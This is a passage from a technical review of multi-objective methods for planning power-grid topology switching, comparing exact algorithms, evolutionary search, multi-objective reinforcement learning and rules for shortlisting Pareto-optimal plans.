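\text{hours away} &= \text{number of hours } t \text{ with } g_t \ne \tilde g
\end{aligned}
$$

The third formula counts each hour with a change as one change, however many couplers the operator has to open or close. It also leaves out changes made at midnight. If the grid is in the reference topology in the evening, and the next day's plan enters a new topology at midnight and stays there all day, the formula gives zero changes, while an operator would count at least one.

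Multiplying the number of available topologies for each of the 24 hours gives about $10^{106}$ possible plans, too many to check one by one. Most of these plans change topology nearly every hour, and nobody would use them. The algorithm instead groups consecutive hours with the same topology into a block and looks for the best topology for each block.

Take three evening hours with fictitious loadings:

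| Topology | 18:00 | 19:00 | 20:00 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 120% | 130% | 115% | 130% |
| P | 90% | 104% | 98% | 104% |
| Q | 101% | 95% | 96% | 101% |

If one topology has to serve all three hours, Q is the best choice, with a worst loading of 101%. If the operator may switch topologies at 19:00, using P for the first hour, at 90%, and Q for the other two lowers the worst loading to 96%. The software can choose the topology for each block separately because the choice in one block does not affect the loading in another.

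A 24-hour day contains only 300 possible blocks, so the software can work out the best loading for all of them in advance. It then enumerates all 44,552 ways to divide the day into blocks with at most five changes. For each division, it tries every way to use the reference topology in some of the blocks, skipping cases where two neighbouring blocks both use it, since they would be one longer block. It repeats all this with a cap of zero, one, two and three extra busbars.

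The formula from Groeneveld and colleagues gives about 3.3 million combinations when five changes are allowed, which a computer can evaluate quickly. Allowing a sixth change would raise the total to about 17 million. The method therefore depends on operators' preference for few changes.

The last step removes dominated results. Three of the objectives take small whole-number values (four for extra busbars, six for changes and 25 for hours away), so there are only 600 combinations. The software stores the lowest loading found for each combination. It keeps a combination only if its loading, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, is lower than that of every other combination with no more extra busbars, changes or hours away.

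For TenneT's congested day, all this takes under three minutes, on top of the load-flow calculations for about 252,000 different topologies.

### The front for one congested day

The front has 83 points, each a different trade-off between the four objectives. These points represent 163,807,652 plans, or about two million per point on average. So many plans share a point because the loading objective counts only the worst hour of the day. If the evening fixes a plan's worst loading at 99%, the morning block can use any permitted topology that stays at or below 99%, and all the resulting plans have the same objective values. One may run at 75% all morning and another at 98%. An operator would prefer the first, so the software should at least compare the loading in the other hours before it picks one plan to represent the point.

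At one end of the front, a plan with five changes and three extra busbars cuts the worst loading from 144.4% in the reference topology to roughly 80%. Some plans keep it below 100% with only two extra busbars, and some do so with a single change.

Every plan that keeps the loading below 100% avoids the reference topology for the whole day, because the hourly loading in that topology is never lower than 100.0%, the value at 01:00. If the limit were not strict and an operator accepted up to 104% for a while, as some do, the reference topology would be acceptable for five hours of the day.

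The formula also leaves out some of the work in the plans with a single change. It does not count the switching at midnight that puts the grid in their starting topology, which has open couplers. These plans are still simple, and an operator facing a peak of 144% would want to see them.

### What the evolutionary search missed

Groeneveld and colleagues tested the evolutionary search extensively to see whether it could find these plans. They tried 12 settings, with populations from 811 to 1,621 plans and mutation probabilities from 5 to 20%. For each setting, they ran the search 15 times from different random starts, for 30 minutes each, and merged the results. The table compares the results from the best setting with the exact front.

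| Result | Block algorithm | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time after load flows | under 3 minutes | 30 minutes per run, 15 runs in parallel |
| Points found on the Pareto front | 83 | 9 |
| Plans found at those points | 163,807,652 | 23 |
| Points found on the second front | 158 | 21 |
| Any plan below 100% | yes | no |

The difference in the number of plans means little, since a population of 1,621 cannot hold millions of them. The points that the evolutionary search missed matter more. An operator who saw only its results would conclude that switching could not clear the overload that day and would probably arrange redispatch, even though a plan with one topology change was available.

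Groeneveld and colleagues point out that 14 of the 83 points belong to plans that never use the reference topology, and that these lie in a region at the edge of the front that the search has trouble reaching. Without those points, the search found 9 of the remaining 69, or 13%. But every plan below 100% is in that region, so the adjusted figure excludes every plan that solves the problem.

Much of the failure probably comes from how the search alters plans. At a mutation probability of 10%, the average child receives a random topology in 2.4 of its 24 hours, and only about 8% of children receive none. A random topology in the middle of a long block adds two changes, one into it and one back. Almost every alteration therefore complicates a simple plan, which makes such plans hard to improve in small steps. Groeneveld and colleagues recognise that mutation works against the switching objective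 and suggest lower rates. They did not test a mutation that replaces the topology of a whole block at once, which would avoid most of the added changes. Their result is strong evidence against this search on this day, but weaker evidence against evolutionary search in general.

Heuristics have done much better elsewhere. *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity* (2026) compares an exact and a heuristic method on systems made up of several subsystems, with failure rate and cost rate as the objectives. In the worst test case, 40% of the heuristic's solutions were suboptimal, but only slightly, and its front looked much like the exact one. The exact method was infeasible with five or more subsystems. For the full system of 14, the heuristic returned 258 solutions in about five seconds, but only the two at the ends of the front are certain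 to be Pareto-optimal.

A grid company may end up in the same position, because a larger grid could have orders of magnitude more available topologies, and calculating the load flows for all of them might take too long. Evolutionary search can also handle objectives that do not fit into blocks, such as the amount of switching between one topology and the next. In either case, it makes sense to test the heuristic first on a smaller grid where the exact front is known.

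### What "exact" covers

The block algorithm is exact for the problem it is given. It finds every trade-off among the listed topologies with at most five changes and three extra busbars, for one forecast and one approximate calculation of the flows. It does not account for other topologies, other forecasts or errors in the approximation.

The error from the approximation is the easiest to quantify. NESO puts the typical error of DC calculations at about 1 to 2% compared with full AC calculations, with a maximum of around 25%. A plan calculated at 97%, like plan C, would usually turn out to be between 95 and 99%, but could exceed 120% in the worst case. NESO also found that no topology-optimisation software yet handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together automatically, accurately and at scale.

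The filter keeps plans that differ by as little as 0.1 percentage points in loading, although the typical DC error is at least ten times larger. Calculating the AC flows may therefore reorder some of the 83 points or remove them from the front. A plan that the filter rejected by half a percentage point may also be better than the one that replaced it, so it would make sense to run the AC check on the 158 points of the second front as well. This would roughly triple the number of trade-offs to check, which is still very few compared with the 252,000 topologies.

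Forecast errors are harder to deal with because the algorithm treats the forecast as certain. Two plans with the same worst loading rank equally even if one depends on a solar park producing exactly as expected. Groeneveld and colleagues also tested only one day, chosen because it was highly congested, so it is unknown how often the front contains a simple plan below 100% on other days.

### Scoring a set of plans

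Researchers developing a heuristic usually compare sets of plans by reducing each set to a single number. Two common measures are the hypervolume and the inverted generational distance. A set can score well on either measure even when it is missing an important plan.

The hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of plans dominates, up to a reference point that is worse than all of them. In the example, let the reference point be four switching actions and 120% loading. With no switching, the best loading is 118%, 2 points below the reference. With one, two and three switching actions, the gaps are 17, 23 and 35 points. The hypervolume of the complete front is therefore $2 + 17 + 23 + 35 = 77$.

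Without plan C, an operator who allows two switching actions has to use B, so the 23 becomes 17 and the total drops to 71, which is still 92% of the maximum. Removing B would lose 15 points and removing D would lose 12, so by this measure C matters much less than either. The score also depends on the reference point. Moving it from 120% to 150% raises the score without C to 97%.

The inverted generational distance starts from the true front. For each point on it, the software measures the distance to the nearest plan that the search found, and then takes the average. Groeneveld and colleagues use a version called IGD+, which counts only the objectives on which the found plan is worse:

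$$\text{IGD}^+ = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \min_{p \in P} \sqrt{\sum_k \max(p_k - f_k,\, 0)^2}$$

Here $F$ is the true front, $P$ is the set of plans found, and $k$ indexes the objectives, each rescaled from 0 at a best value to 1 at a worst value. For the loading, Groeneveld and colleagues use the best and worst values of all feasible plans, 77.3% and 212.5%. For the other three objectives, they use the limits set for the search. In the example, if the search finds A, B and D, only C adds to the score. The nearest plan found is B, whose loading is 6 percentage points worse than C's. The loadings of the five plans span 33 percentage points, so the rescaled difference is 6/33, or 0.18. Averaged over the four points in $F$, the score is 0.045, which looks excellent because a perfect score is 0.

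Both measures give the step from 97% to 103% the same weight as any other six-point change. For an operator, crossing 100% means that a single failure could now cause an overload.

This affects how reassuring studies of weighted sums are. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, tested knapsack and assignment problems and found that supported points almost always represent the whole front well, although unsupported points outnumber them. Könen and Stiglmayr (2026), in *Supportedness in Multi-Objective Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, found that for flows through networks, the full set of supported points kept a near-optimal hypervolume, but the corner points alone did much worse when the connections had high capacities.

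The distinction matters when weights are drawn at random. If plan C had a loading of exactly 94%, it would lie on the line between B and D, so it would be supported but not a corner. It would tie with them at $w = 9$ and lose at every other weight, so a random draw would practically never return it. Even when the hypervolume is near-optimal, the missing points may include the one an operator needs.

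The TenneT experiment is an example. Groeneveld and colleagues chose their best setting because it had the lowest IGD+, yet it still found no plan below 100%. In one set of results, the IGD+ score improved noticeably after about 23 minutes, although the search had found no more Pareto-optimal points. For more detail, they also counted how many points the search had found on each of the first ten fronts. This count shows how many points are missing but weights every point equally.

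A developer could add a test based on the operator's question. For a few loading limits, such as 95, 100 and 105%, the developer would use the limit method to find the fewest changes that can meet each one, then compare these numbers with the best plans in the heuristic's set. This would reveal the gap that the averages don't show. The limit method would also supply the missing plans, which the software could add to the set.

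## Training control policies for several objectives

A search for plans depends on a forecast and must be repeated when the forecast changes. Software can instead prepare a policy weeks ahead and apply it in moments to whatever situation arises. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent operates a simulated network, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. This produces one policy with one trade-off, but an operator who wants a choice needs several.

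### Rewards with several parts

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. After five minutes on a simulated grid, it might contain 0.6 for spare line capacity, −1 for being away from the reference topology, and 0 for switching because nothing changed. Hayes and colleagues define the value of a policy $\pi$ as the average total of these vectors over many runs:

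$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value has one number per objective, so dominance works as it does for plans, except that higher numbers are better.

Many methods then return to the weighted sum. They look for a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. In symbols, for every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ there is a policy $\pi$ in the set such that

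$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for every policy } \pi'.$$

This gives each run a single number to maximise, as in the search for plans. But Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from what people want before deciding what kind of set to compute. A weighted sum works well if, for example, the objectives are quantities of goods with market prices. It works less well for an operator who considers a loading of 101% much worse than 99%, but 91% hardly worse than 89%.

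The software can train a separate neural network for each policy or a single network that takes the weights as an extra input. Hayes and colleagues cite a comparison in which the single network worked best when preferences changed in real time. Both methods require training on many different weights, which *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026) lists as a drawback.

### Choosing which weights to train

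Neighbouring weights often lead to the same policy, so training at hundreds of random weights would waste most of the effort. Deep optimistic linear support, which Mossalam, Assael and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses the policies found so far to choose the next weights. It works as follows:

1. Train one policy for each extreme, with all the weight on a single objective.
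2. Run each policy in the simulator and record its average result on every objective.
3. Find the corner weights, at which the best policies found so far tie.
4. Train a policy at the corner where the largest improvement is still possible.
5. Keep the new policy if it is the best for some weights, find the new corners, and repeat until no corner promises enough improvement.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose that four possible policies have the average results shown in plans A (no switching actions, 118% loading), B (one, 103%), C (two, 97%) and D (three, 85%). As before, training minimizes the loading plus a penalty for each switching action. Let this penalty range from 0 to 20 points, the two extremes.

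| Training run | Price per switching action | Best policy | New corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D (cost 85) | none yet |
| 2 | 20 | A (cost 118) | 11, where A and D tie |
| 3 | 11 | B (cost 114) | 9 (B and D), 15 (A and B) |
| 4 | 9 | no improvement | none |
| 5 | 15 | no improvement | none |

The algorithm tries the corner at a price of 9 before the one at 15 because a new policy could reduce the cost more there. When the lowest possible cost is plotted against the price, the curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The line from 85 at a price of 0 to 114 at a price of 11 passes through 108.7 at a price of 9. The best policy so far costs 112 there, so a new one could reduce the cost by at most 3.3 points. At a price of 15, it could reduce the cost by at most 2.2 points.

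Five training runs find all three policies that a weighted sum can reach. As in the search for plans, C is missing because no weighted sum can reach it.

This calculation assumes that each training run finds the best policy for its weights. Exact planning methods can bound their error, but Mossalam and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, cannot. If the run at a price of 11 ended with a policy no better than A or D, no corners would remain, and the algorithm would stop with two policies without finding B.

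To save time, a new run can start from the network trained for the nearest weights. Mossalam and colleagues got the best results when they copied every layer except the last, which they reset at random to help the new run move away from the old solution. They tested the method on two small problems. In one, a car has to climb a hill quickly without using much fuel. In the other, a submarine searches a 10 by 11 grid for treasures, and the more valuable ones are farther away. They changed the treasure values so that the best route to every treasure was in the convex coverage set, so their results don't show how well the method works on problems with options like plan C.

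### A trial on five substations

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) applied the method to grid switching. They know of no earlier study that trained a set of policies for this task. The team includes staff of TenneT and the German grid company 50Hertz. They used a test grid with five substations in Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE. They had 20 week-long scenarios, each with 2,016 five-minute steps, split into 16 for training, two for validation and two for testing.

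The agent receives three rewards:

- For line loading, the software squares the spare capacity of each line and adds the results. An overloaded line counts as zero.
- For topological deviation, the agent gets a bonus in the reference topology, a small penalty when a few substations differ from it, and a larger penalty when more do.
- For switching frequency, it gets a bonus, a small penalty or a larger penalty, depending on the number of switching actions within a set interval such as an hour or a day.

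As printed, the loading reward can be higher when one line has no margin left than when every line has some. If two lines can each carry 100 units and both carry 70, each has 30 to spare, and the reward is 900 + 900 = 1,800. If one carries 50 and the other is at its limit, the reward is 2,500. An operator who compared policies by this number could easily pick the less safe one.

Lautenbacher and colleagues tested whether corner weights help by comparing them with random weights, keeping the extremes in both cases. The mean hypervolume (the size of the region that a set dominates) was 44.62 with corner weights and 37.35 with random ones. The standard deviations were 27.32 and 31.67, so the difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance.

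The gap is clearer on the inverted generational distance, for which lower is better, with 0.84 ± 0.20 for the corner weights against 2.22 ± 0.12. But calculating this distance requires the true front, which nobody knows for this grid. Lautenbacher and colleagues instead used the best results from both methods combined, and most of those came from the corner weights, so that method is partly being compared with its own results. Corner weights plausibly make better use of training, but the evidence from this trial is modest.

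Lautenbacher and colleagues compared the episode duration of policies trained on all three rewards with that of a policy trained on line loading alone. Episode duration is the share of the week for which a policy keeps the simulated grid running. In some tests, an adversary disconnected lines at random, and in others, the agents received less training.

| Test | Three rewards | Loading only | Difference in percentage points |
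|---|---|---|---|
| No disconnections, full training | 94.83% | 82.66% | 12.17 |
| Up to two disconnections a day | 97.68% | 58.61% | 39.07 |
| Up to four disconnections a day | 90.33% | 66.47% | 23.86 |
| 75% of the training | 90.44% | 84.95% | 5.49 |
| 50% of the training | 95.27% | 73.39% | 21.88 |

(The paper prints the first difference as 10.17, which does not match its own figures.)

Lautenbacher and colleagues attribute the advantage to the additional objectives, because an agent that learns to switch rarely and stay close to the reference topology leaves the grid more robust. This makes sense, since a grid with fewer open couplers has more paths left when a line fails.

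However, the comparison is uneven. For each random start, the researchers trained several multi-objective policies with different weights and kept the one that survived longest, but they compared it with only one single-objective policy. If the extra objectives made no difference and survival varied by chance around a mean of 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single policy would average 80%, but the best of five would average about 92%. That difference of about 12 points is as large as the gap in the test without disconnections.

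Random variation of this size would not explain a gap of 39 points, but survival may vary much more in a test with only two scenarios. A policy that survives one week and fails on the first day of the other scores between 50 and 57%. Some of the results also look like noise. The policy trained on loading alone survived longer with up to four disconnections a day than with up to two, and the policies trained on three rewards did slightly better with half the training than with all of it. Lautenbacher and colleagues give no standard deviations for these results and do not say whether they used the validation weeks or the test weeks to select the best policy.

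A fairer test would be to train the loading-only agent as many times, pick the best policy on each side using the validation weeks, and compare the two on a few dozen new weeks.

The selection step also takes the choice away from the operator. The software computes a set of policies, leaves out those trained at the extremes, and recommends the one with the longest survival, because Lautenbacher and colleagues regard keeping the grid running as the operator's ultimate goal. An operator who wanted to weigh loading against switching would receive a single policy, selected on a fourth criterion, survival. Survival would be more useful as a filter. The software could discard every policy that lets the grid fail in a test and show the operator the others, with their loading, deviation and switching.

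AI4REALNET, an EU research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, supported the study. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering work up to September 2025, also lists an imitation-learning agent for preference-based decisions. The report gives no figures for how well operators can choose with the agent.

### One agent and a planner

*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, by El Manyari and colleagues at the Austrian company enliteAI and at TenneT, uses TenneT data with 1,659 substations and 1,338 lines. They argue that current multi-objective learning methods cannot handle the number of states and actions in a grid this large, so they train one agent with fixed weights and use a planner to produce the trade-offs. The two objectives are the worst N-1 loading of the day and the number of topology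 changes.

They built two versions of the agent. One considers a single hour and builds a topology by changing one substation after another. It receives a reward only for the finished topology:

$$R = 0.15\,R_1 + 0.7\,R_2 + 0.15\,R_3$$

$R_1$ rises as the N-1 loading in that hour falls. $R_2$ counts the consecutive hours the topology would keep loading below 100%, and $R_3$ rises as the highest loading over those hours falls. The other version uses AlphaZero and covers the whole day, with a weight of 0.95 on low loading and 0.05 on keeping the previous hour's topology.

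The planner uses the trained agent to generate one topology for each of the 24 hours and simulates how each would perform later in the day. It then tries every combination of hours at which the topology could change. There are 24 combinations with one change, 276 with two, and about 17 million in total. For each number of changes, it keeps the plan whose worst loading is lowest, much as the limit method would, and then removes the dominated plans. The operator receives the remaining plans, rather than a policy, within minutes.

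El Manyari and colleagues trained the agents on 50 days and tested them on 31 other days from the same period and 181 later days. They count a day as solved if at least one plan keeps the N-1 loading below 100%. Their method solved all 31 days from the same period and over 75% of the later ones. It did better than a set of four fixed plans: the reference topology, each of two changes that operators already use on its own, and both changes together. The plans with the lowest loading needed fewer than two changes on average.

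This is much stronger evidence than the trial on five substations. The data come from a real grid, and most of the test days are later than the training days, as they would be in practice. Still, up to 45 of the later days remained unsolved. El Manyari and colleagues attribute the weaker results to situations that were rare in training, so regular retraining might help. But on some of those days, there may be no permitted topology that clears the overload. Running the exact method of Groeneveld and colleagues on the unsolved days could settle this. Like that method, the planner relies on the DC approximation, so a day counted as solved could still show an overload in a full calculation.

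The fixed weights also limit what the planner can offer. The data contain about 100,000 permitted topologies, but the planner works with at most 24, and the weights influence which ones the agent suggests. Suppose topology P keeps the loading below the limit for nine hours, at 98%, while topology Q lowers it to 80% but for only two hours. El Manyari and colleagues do not specify the exact form of the rewards. If $R_1$ and $R_3$ are the margin below 100% as a fraction, and $R_2$ is the number of hours divided by 24, P scores 0.27 and Q scores 0.12, so the agent suggests P. An operator willing to accept another switch for a wide margin during the evening peak would want Q, but the planner cannot offer it because the agent did not suggest it.

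The planner can therefore find only the best front that the agent's suggestions allow, and the true front may be considerably better. One remedy would be to train three or four agents with different weights and give the planner all their suggestions, though this would require more training and a longer search. El Manyari and colleagues propose a related extension for a third objective, the number of substations that differ from the reference topology. The agent would receive a fixed value for this number, and the software would compute a front for each value and merge the results. They also suggest generating several plans for the same point on the front, which would help an operator who cannot switch at a particular substation.

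### What an average hides

A plan covers one day, but a policy acts on many. Its value is an average over those days, and that average may not match what happens on any of them.

A policy could choose between plans B and D by a coin toss every evening. On average, it would use two switching actions and have a loading of 94%. By these averages it would dominate plan C, which also uses two switching actions but has a loading of 97%. But each day would have either a loading of 103%, which is an overload, or three switching actions. An operator who wants to stay below 100% with at most two switching actions can do so every day with C but never with the coin toss.

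Mixes like this are one reason researchers often settle for the convex coverage set. According to Hayes and colleagues, random mixes of its policies are enough to satisfy any preference about average results, if more of each objective is always better. They also warn against allowing random policies in every setting. A random policy for a dam might perform excellently on average but still have some chance of opening the gates and emptying the reservoir, which would be catastrophic for a nearby town.

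The underlying question is when to apply the operator's preferences. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the total reward vector of one run, such as one day, and let $u$ be the utility, a function that turns such a vector into a single score. The software can maximise either of these quantities:

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \quad \text{(utility of the average)} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})] \quad \text{(average utility)}$$

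Suppose each switching action adds 14 points to a plan's score, any loading above 100% adds a penalty of 10, and lower scores are better. Plan A then scores 128, B 127, C 125 and D 127, so C is the best of the four. If the software averages the outcomes first, the mix of B and D has a loading of 94% and two switching actions, so it avoids the penalty, scores 122 and appears to beat C. If the software scores each day first, the mix scores 127 every day, and C is better. Without the penalty, the score is a weighted sum, and both calculations give 122 for the mix. The order matters only when the preference is not a weighted sum, as with any preference that includes a limit.

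*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends calculating the utility of the average outcome when a policy runs many times and its results add up for the same user. Averaging the utility of each run fits better when the policy runs only a few times or the results do not add up. Grid switching has features of both cases. Wear on a coupler adds up over the years, so the average number of switching actions is a sensible measure. Overloads are different, because a wide margin on Tuesday does not offset an overload on Wednesday.

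Average utility is harder to train for. Most reinforcement learning methods choose each action based only on future rewards. But if an operator wants at most three switching actions a day, the right decision at six in the evening depends on how many the policy has already used. The software has to include such running totals in its description of the situation. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had defined a coverage set for average utility. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 definition that in theory includes the best policies under both criteria.

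Mertens and colleagues add that one problem can involve several timescales at once. In their example, three employees of a fictitious company share three tasks that involve toxic substances. More skilled employees receive a lower dose from the same task. If the most skilled employee always takes the most toxic task and the least skilled takes the least toxic, the typical doses are 17.5, 10 and 8 units a day, all below the daily threshold of 25. Over 30 days, however, the most skilled employee accumulates 525 units, which exceeds the monthly threshold of 400.

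In their experiment, training on daily doses roughly produced this fixed assignment. Training on average utility over a month produced a rotation that kept everyone near 400 units but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. Training on the utility of the average protected two employees at the expense of the third. Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the scores for all three timescales and searched for a policy that did well on the product. This policy gave the most toxic task to the least skilled employee even more often, at a typical dose of 56 units a day. Each score adds up the results for the three employees, so protecting two can outweigh the harm to the third.

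The experiment is small and artificial, with three random starts per method, but it shows that the choice of criterion can change the policy and that combining the timescales in one formula does not guarantee a safe result. Mertens and colleagues consider training for several timescales at once an open problem.

A simple partial remedy for the grid is to add the share of days with an overload as a separate objective. The mix of B and D then scores 50% and plan C scores 0%, so the mix no longer dominates C. The loading reward in the trial by Lautenbacher and colleagues does not include this measure, so a policy could earn a good average there despite frequent overloads.

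### Evolutionary search for reservoir policies

Researchers in water management were computing sets of policies well before the first such study of grid topology. Their established method is evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search. The designer writes the release rule as a formula with adjustable numbers, often a sum of radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped curves. The formula might take the water levels and the month as inputs and give the release from each dam. The software simulates the river with different numbers in the formula, measures the result on every objective, and improves the numbers through the kind of evolutionary search described earlier for plans. This method needs neither weights nor a reward at every step.

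*Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) notes that optimising general rules of this kind takes much less computation than the alternatives. The method also gives the designer more freedom in defining objectives, because it scores a complete simulation. An objective can be the worst water shortage in 20 years or the number of years with a flood. The designer can also apply a utility to each run before averaging, which avoids the problem with the coin toss.

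*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three multi-objective learning algorithms on a model of the Nile. Each policy sets the monthly releases from four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt for 20 years. The four objectives are to reduce irrigation shortages in Egypt, reduce them in Sudan, keep enough water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam to generate power, and generate more hydropower at Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The table shows averages over five random starts.

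| Method | Hypervolume, relative to policy search | Policies in the set | Sparsity (lower means denser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary policy search | 100% | 327 | 3.95 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 | 150.64 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 | 7.75 |
| CapQL | 1% | 9 | 7.72 |

Osika and colleagues put both PCN and CapQL at 10 to 11% in their text, but the hypervolumes in their table give about 1% for CapQL. With either figure, the evolutionary method performed far better than both.

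GPI-LS found only 41 policies, but they cover varied trade-offs. PCN and CapQL have much better (lower) sparsity scores because their policies are concentrated in a small part of the range. A dense set is useful only if it covers the trade-offs that people care about. This is a reason for caution about the lower sparsity that Lautenbacher and colleagues report for their grid policies.

The methods used different amounts of simulation. Osika and colleagues trained each learning algorithm for 200,000 monthly steps, or about 830 simulated periods of 20 years. The evolutionary method evaluated 20,000 candidate policies. If each evaluation covered one 20-year period, it used 4.8 million monthly steps, 24 times as many. Osika and colleagues chose these amounts after observing when each method stopped improving, so extra training might not have helped the learning algorithms much. The results are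 good evidence that the evolutionary method finds better policies when it has enough simulation time, but they do not show which method is better when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

Different random starts also led GPI-LS and PCN to different parts of the front. For both methods, the merged results of all five runs contained more policies than a typical single run, while each run of the evolutionary method found about as many as its merged set contained. A user who trained GPI-LS only once would see options that depended partly on the random start. On the Nile, where each objective matters most to a particular country, the missing policies might include the compromise that all three could accept. Merging several runs reduces this risk but multiplies the training time.

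It is uncertain whether evolutionary policy search would do as well on a power grid. The Nile policies use only five inputs (the four water levels and the month) and produce four releases that can vary smoothly. A compact formula that picks one of 100,000 topologies is much harder to write, where a small change in the numbers could open a coupler at a different substation.

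## Cutting the set down to a shortlist

A computed set is often too large for an operator to read. The exact method found 83 trade-offs for one congested day on TenneT's grid, and evolutionary policy search found 327 policies for the Nile. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that Belgian operators try to settle on a topology in under 30 minutes, and that the software can use at most 15 of them. The other 15 minutes would give an operator about 11 seconds for each of 83 options.

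No option on the Pareto front dominates another, so dominance cannot shorten the set further. Any rule that removes more options must use another criterion for what the operator needs, such as strong contrast between options or fair coverage of the whole range. GridOptions, for example, groups plans by substation. Choosing any such rule settles part of the decision before the operator sees the options.

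### Four rules, four shortlists

Most rules measure how far apart two options are. The objectives have different units, so the software first rescales each one. In the running example, the scale goes from 0 for the best value on the front to 1 for the worst. Written as (switching, loading), plan A becomes (0, 1), B (0.333, 0.545), C (0.667, 0.364) and D (1, 0). The distance between two plans is the sum of their differences on the two objectives, which for A and B is 0.333 + 0.455 = 0.788.

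Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three rules based on such distances:

- Spread, which they call uniformity, makes the smallest distance between any two shown options as large as possible.
- Coverage makes the largest distance from an omitted option to its nearest shown option as small as possible.
- Directed coverage, their own proposal, resembles coverage but counts only the objectives on which the omitted option is better, because that is what the operator loses by not seeing it.

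For a shortlist $S$ from a front $F$, with $d$ as the distance and all objectives to be minimised, the three rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{spread:} \quad & \max_S \; \min_{x \ne y \in S} d(x,y) \\
\text{coverage:} \quad & \min_S \; \max_{a \in F} \; \min_{s \in S} d(a,s) \\
\text{directed coverage:} \quad & \min_S \; \max_{a \in F} \; \min_{s \in S} \sum_k \max(s_k - a_k,\, 0)
\end{aligned}
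$$

A fourth rule picks the shortlist with the largest hypervolume. The table gives the scores of all six possible pairs, with the best score in each column in bold. The hypervolume is measured from the reference point (1.1, 1.1).

| Shown | Spread (higher is better) | Coverage (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) | Hypervolume (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
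| A, C | 1.30 | **0.70** | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| A, D | **2.00** | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| B, C | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.36 | **0.50** |
| B, D | 1.21 | 0.79 | **0.33** | 0.48 |
| C, D | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Each rule picks a different pair. With two places and two objectives, spread always picks the two ends of the front. The operator would see a plan that leaves the loading at 118% and a plan with three switching actions, but not C, which clears the overload with two. C would still be left out if there were a third place, because spread would give it to B. *Exact Dynamic Programming for Solow–Polasky Diversity Subset Selection on Lines and Staircases* (2026) studies a related rule that favours equal gaps. With three places, that rule would also pick A, B and D.

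Moving the reference point for the hypervolume from 1.1 to 1.5 on both objectives changes the pair from B and C to B and D, and moving it to 2 changes the pair to A and D. A distant reference point favours the ends of the front. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, by El Manyari and colleagues, scores plans using a reference point of 310% loading and 25 topology changes. The paper does not use this point to make a shortlist, but in the example it would also lead to A and D.

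Rescaling also involves a judgement about how much loading one switching action is worth. The front spans three switching actions and 33 percentage points of loading, so one action counts as much as 11 points. Nobody chose that ratio, and it would be different on another day. If one action counted as much as 20 points, directed coverage would pick A and C instead of B and D.

None of the four rules accounts for the 100% limit. A developer could reserve one place for the plan that meets the limit with the fewest switching actions and let the rule fill the others. Spread would then pair C with A, a more useful choice for an operator than A and D.

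### Knee points and tolerances

A knee point is an option beyond which further improvement on one objective suddenly requires a much larger sacrifice on another. In the example, the first switching action lowers the loading by 15 points and the second by only 6, so B is the knee point. A shortlist of only the knee point would therefore consist of B, which leaves an overload after a failure.

*Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) makes a similar judgement. It proposes excluding very steep or flat parts of the front, where a minor gain on one objective causes a major loss on another, and calls them "practically irrelevant". This is reasonable when an objective has no important threshold. But if two extra switching actions lower the loading only from 101% to 99%, the operator may need that small gain because it brings the loading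 below the 100% limit.

The developer can also set a tolerance that determines the length of the shortlist. *Approximate Pareto Frontiers for Submodular Utility and Cost Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a method in which one option represents the more expensive ones whose benefit is greater by no more than the tolerance. The shortlist therefore includes more options from steep parts of the front than from flat parts.

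For the grid, the tolerance could be 10 percentage points of loading. The software would show A, then B because it is 15 points lower. It would skip C, which is only 6 points below B, and show D. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would show all four. An operator can discuss a tolerance in percentage points more easily than a reference point, but a tolerance can still hide C.

### Testing the rules

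Boehmer and Wittmann borrow a method from voting theory, where researchers state the requirements a fair rule should meet, called axioms, and check which rules meet them. They treat the options as candidates and the objectives as voters, and they propose five axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Spread | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A shown option stays on the shortlist if it improves | no | no | yes |
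| ε-split-proofness | Replacing an option with two near-copies does not bring both onto the shortlist or otherwise change it | yes | no | no |
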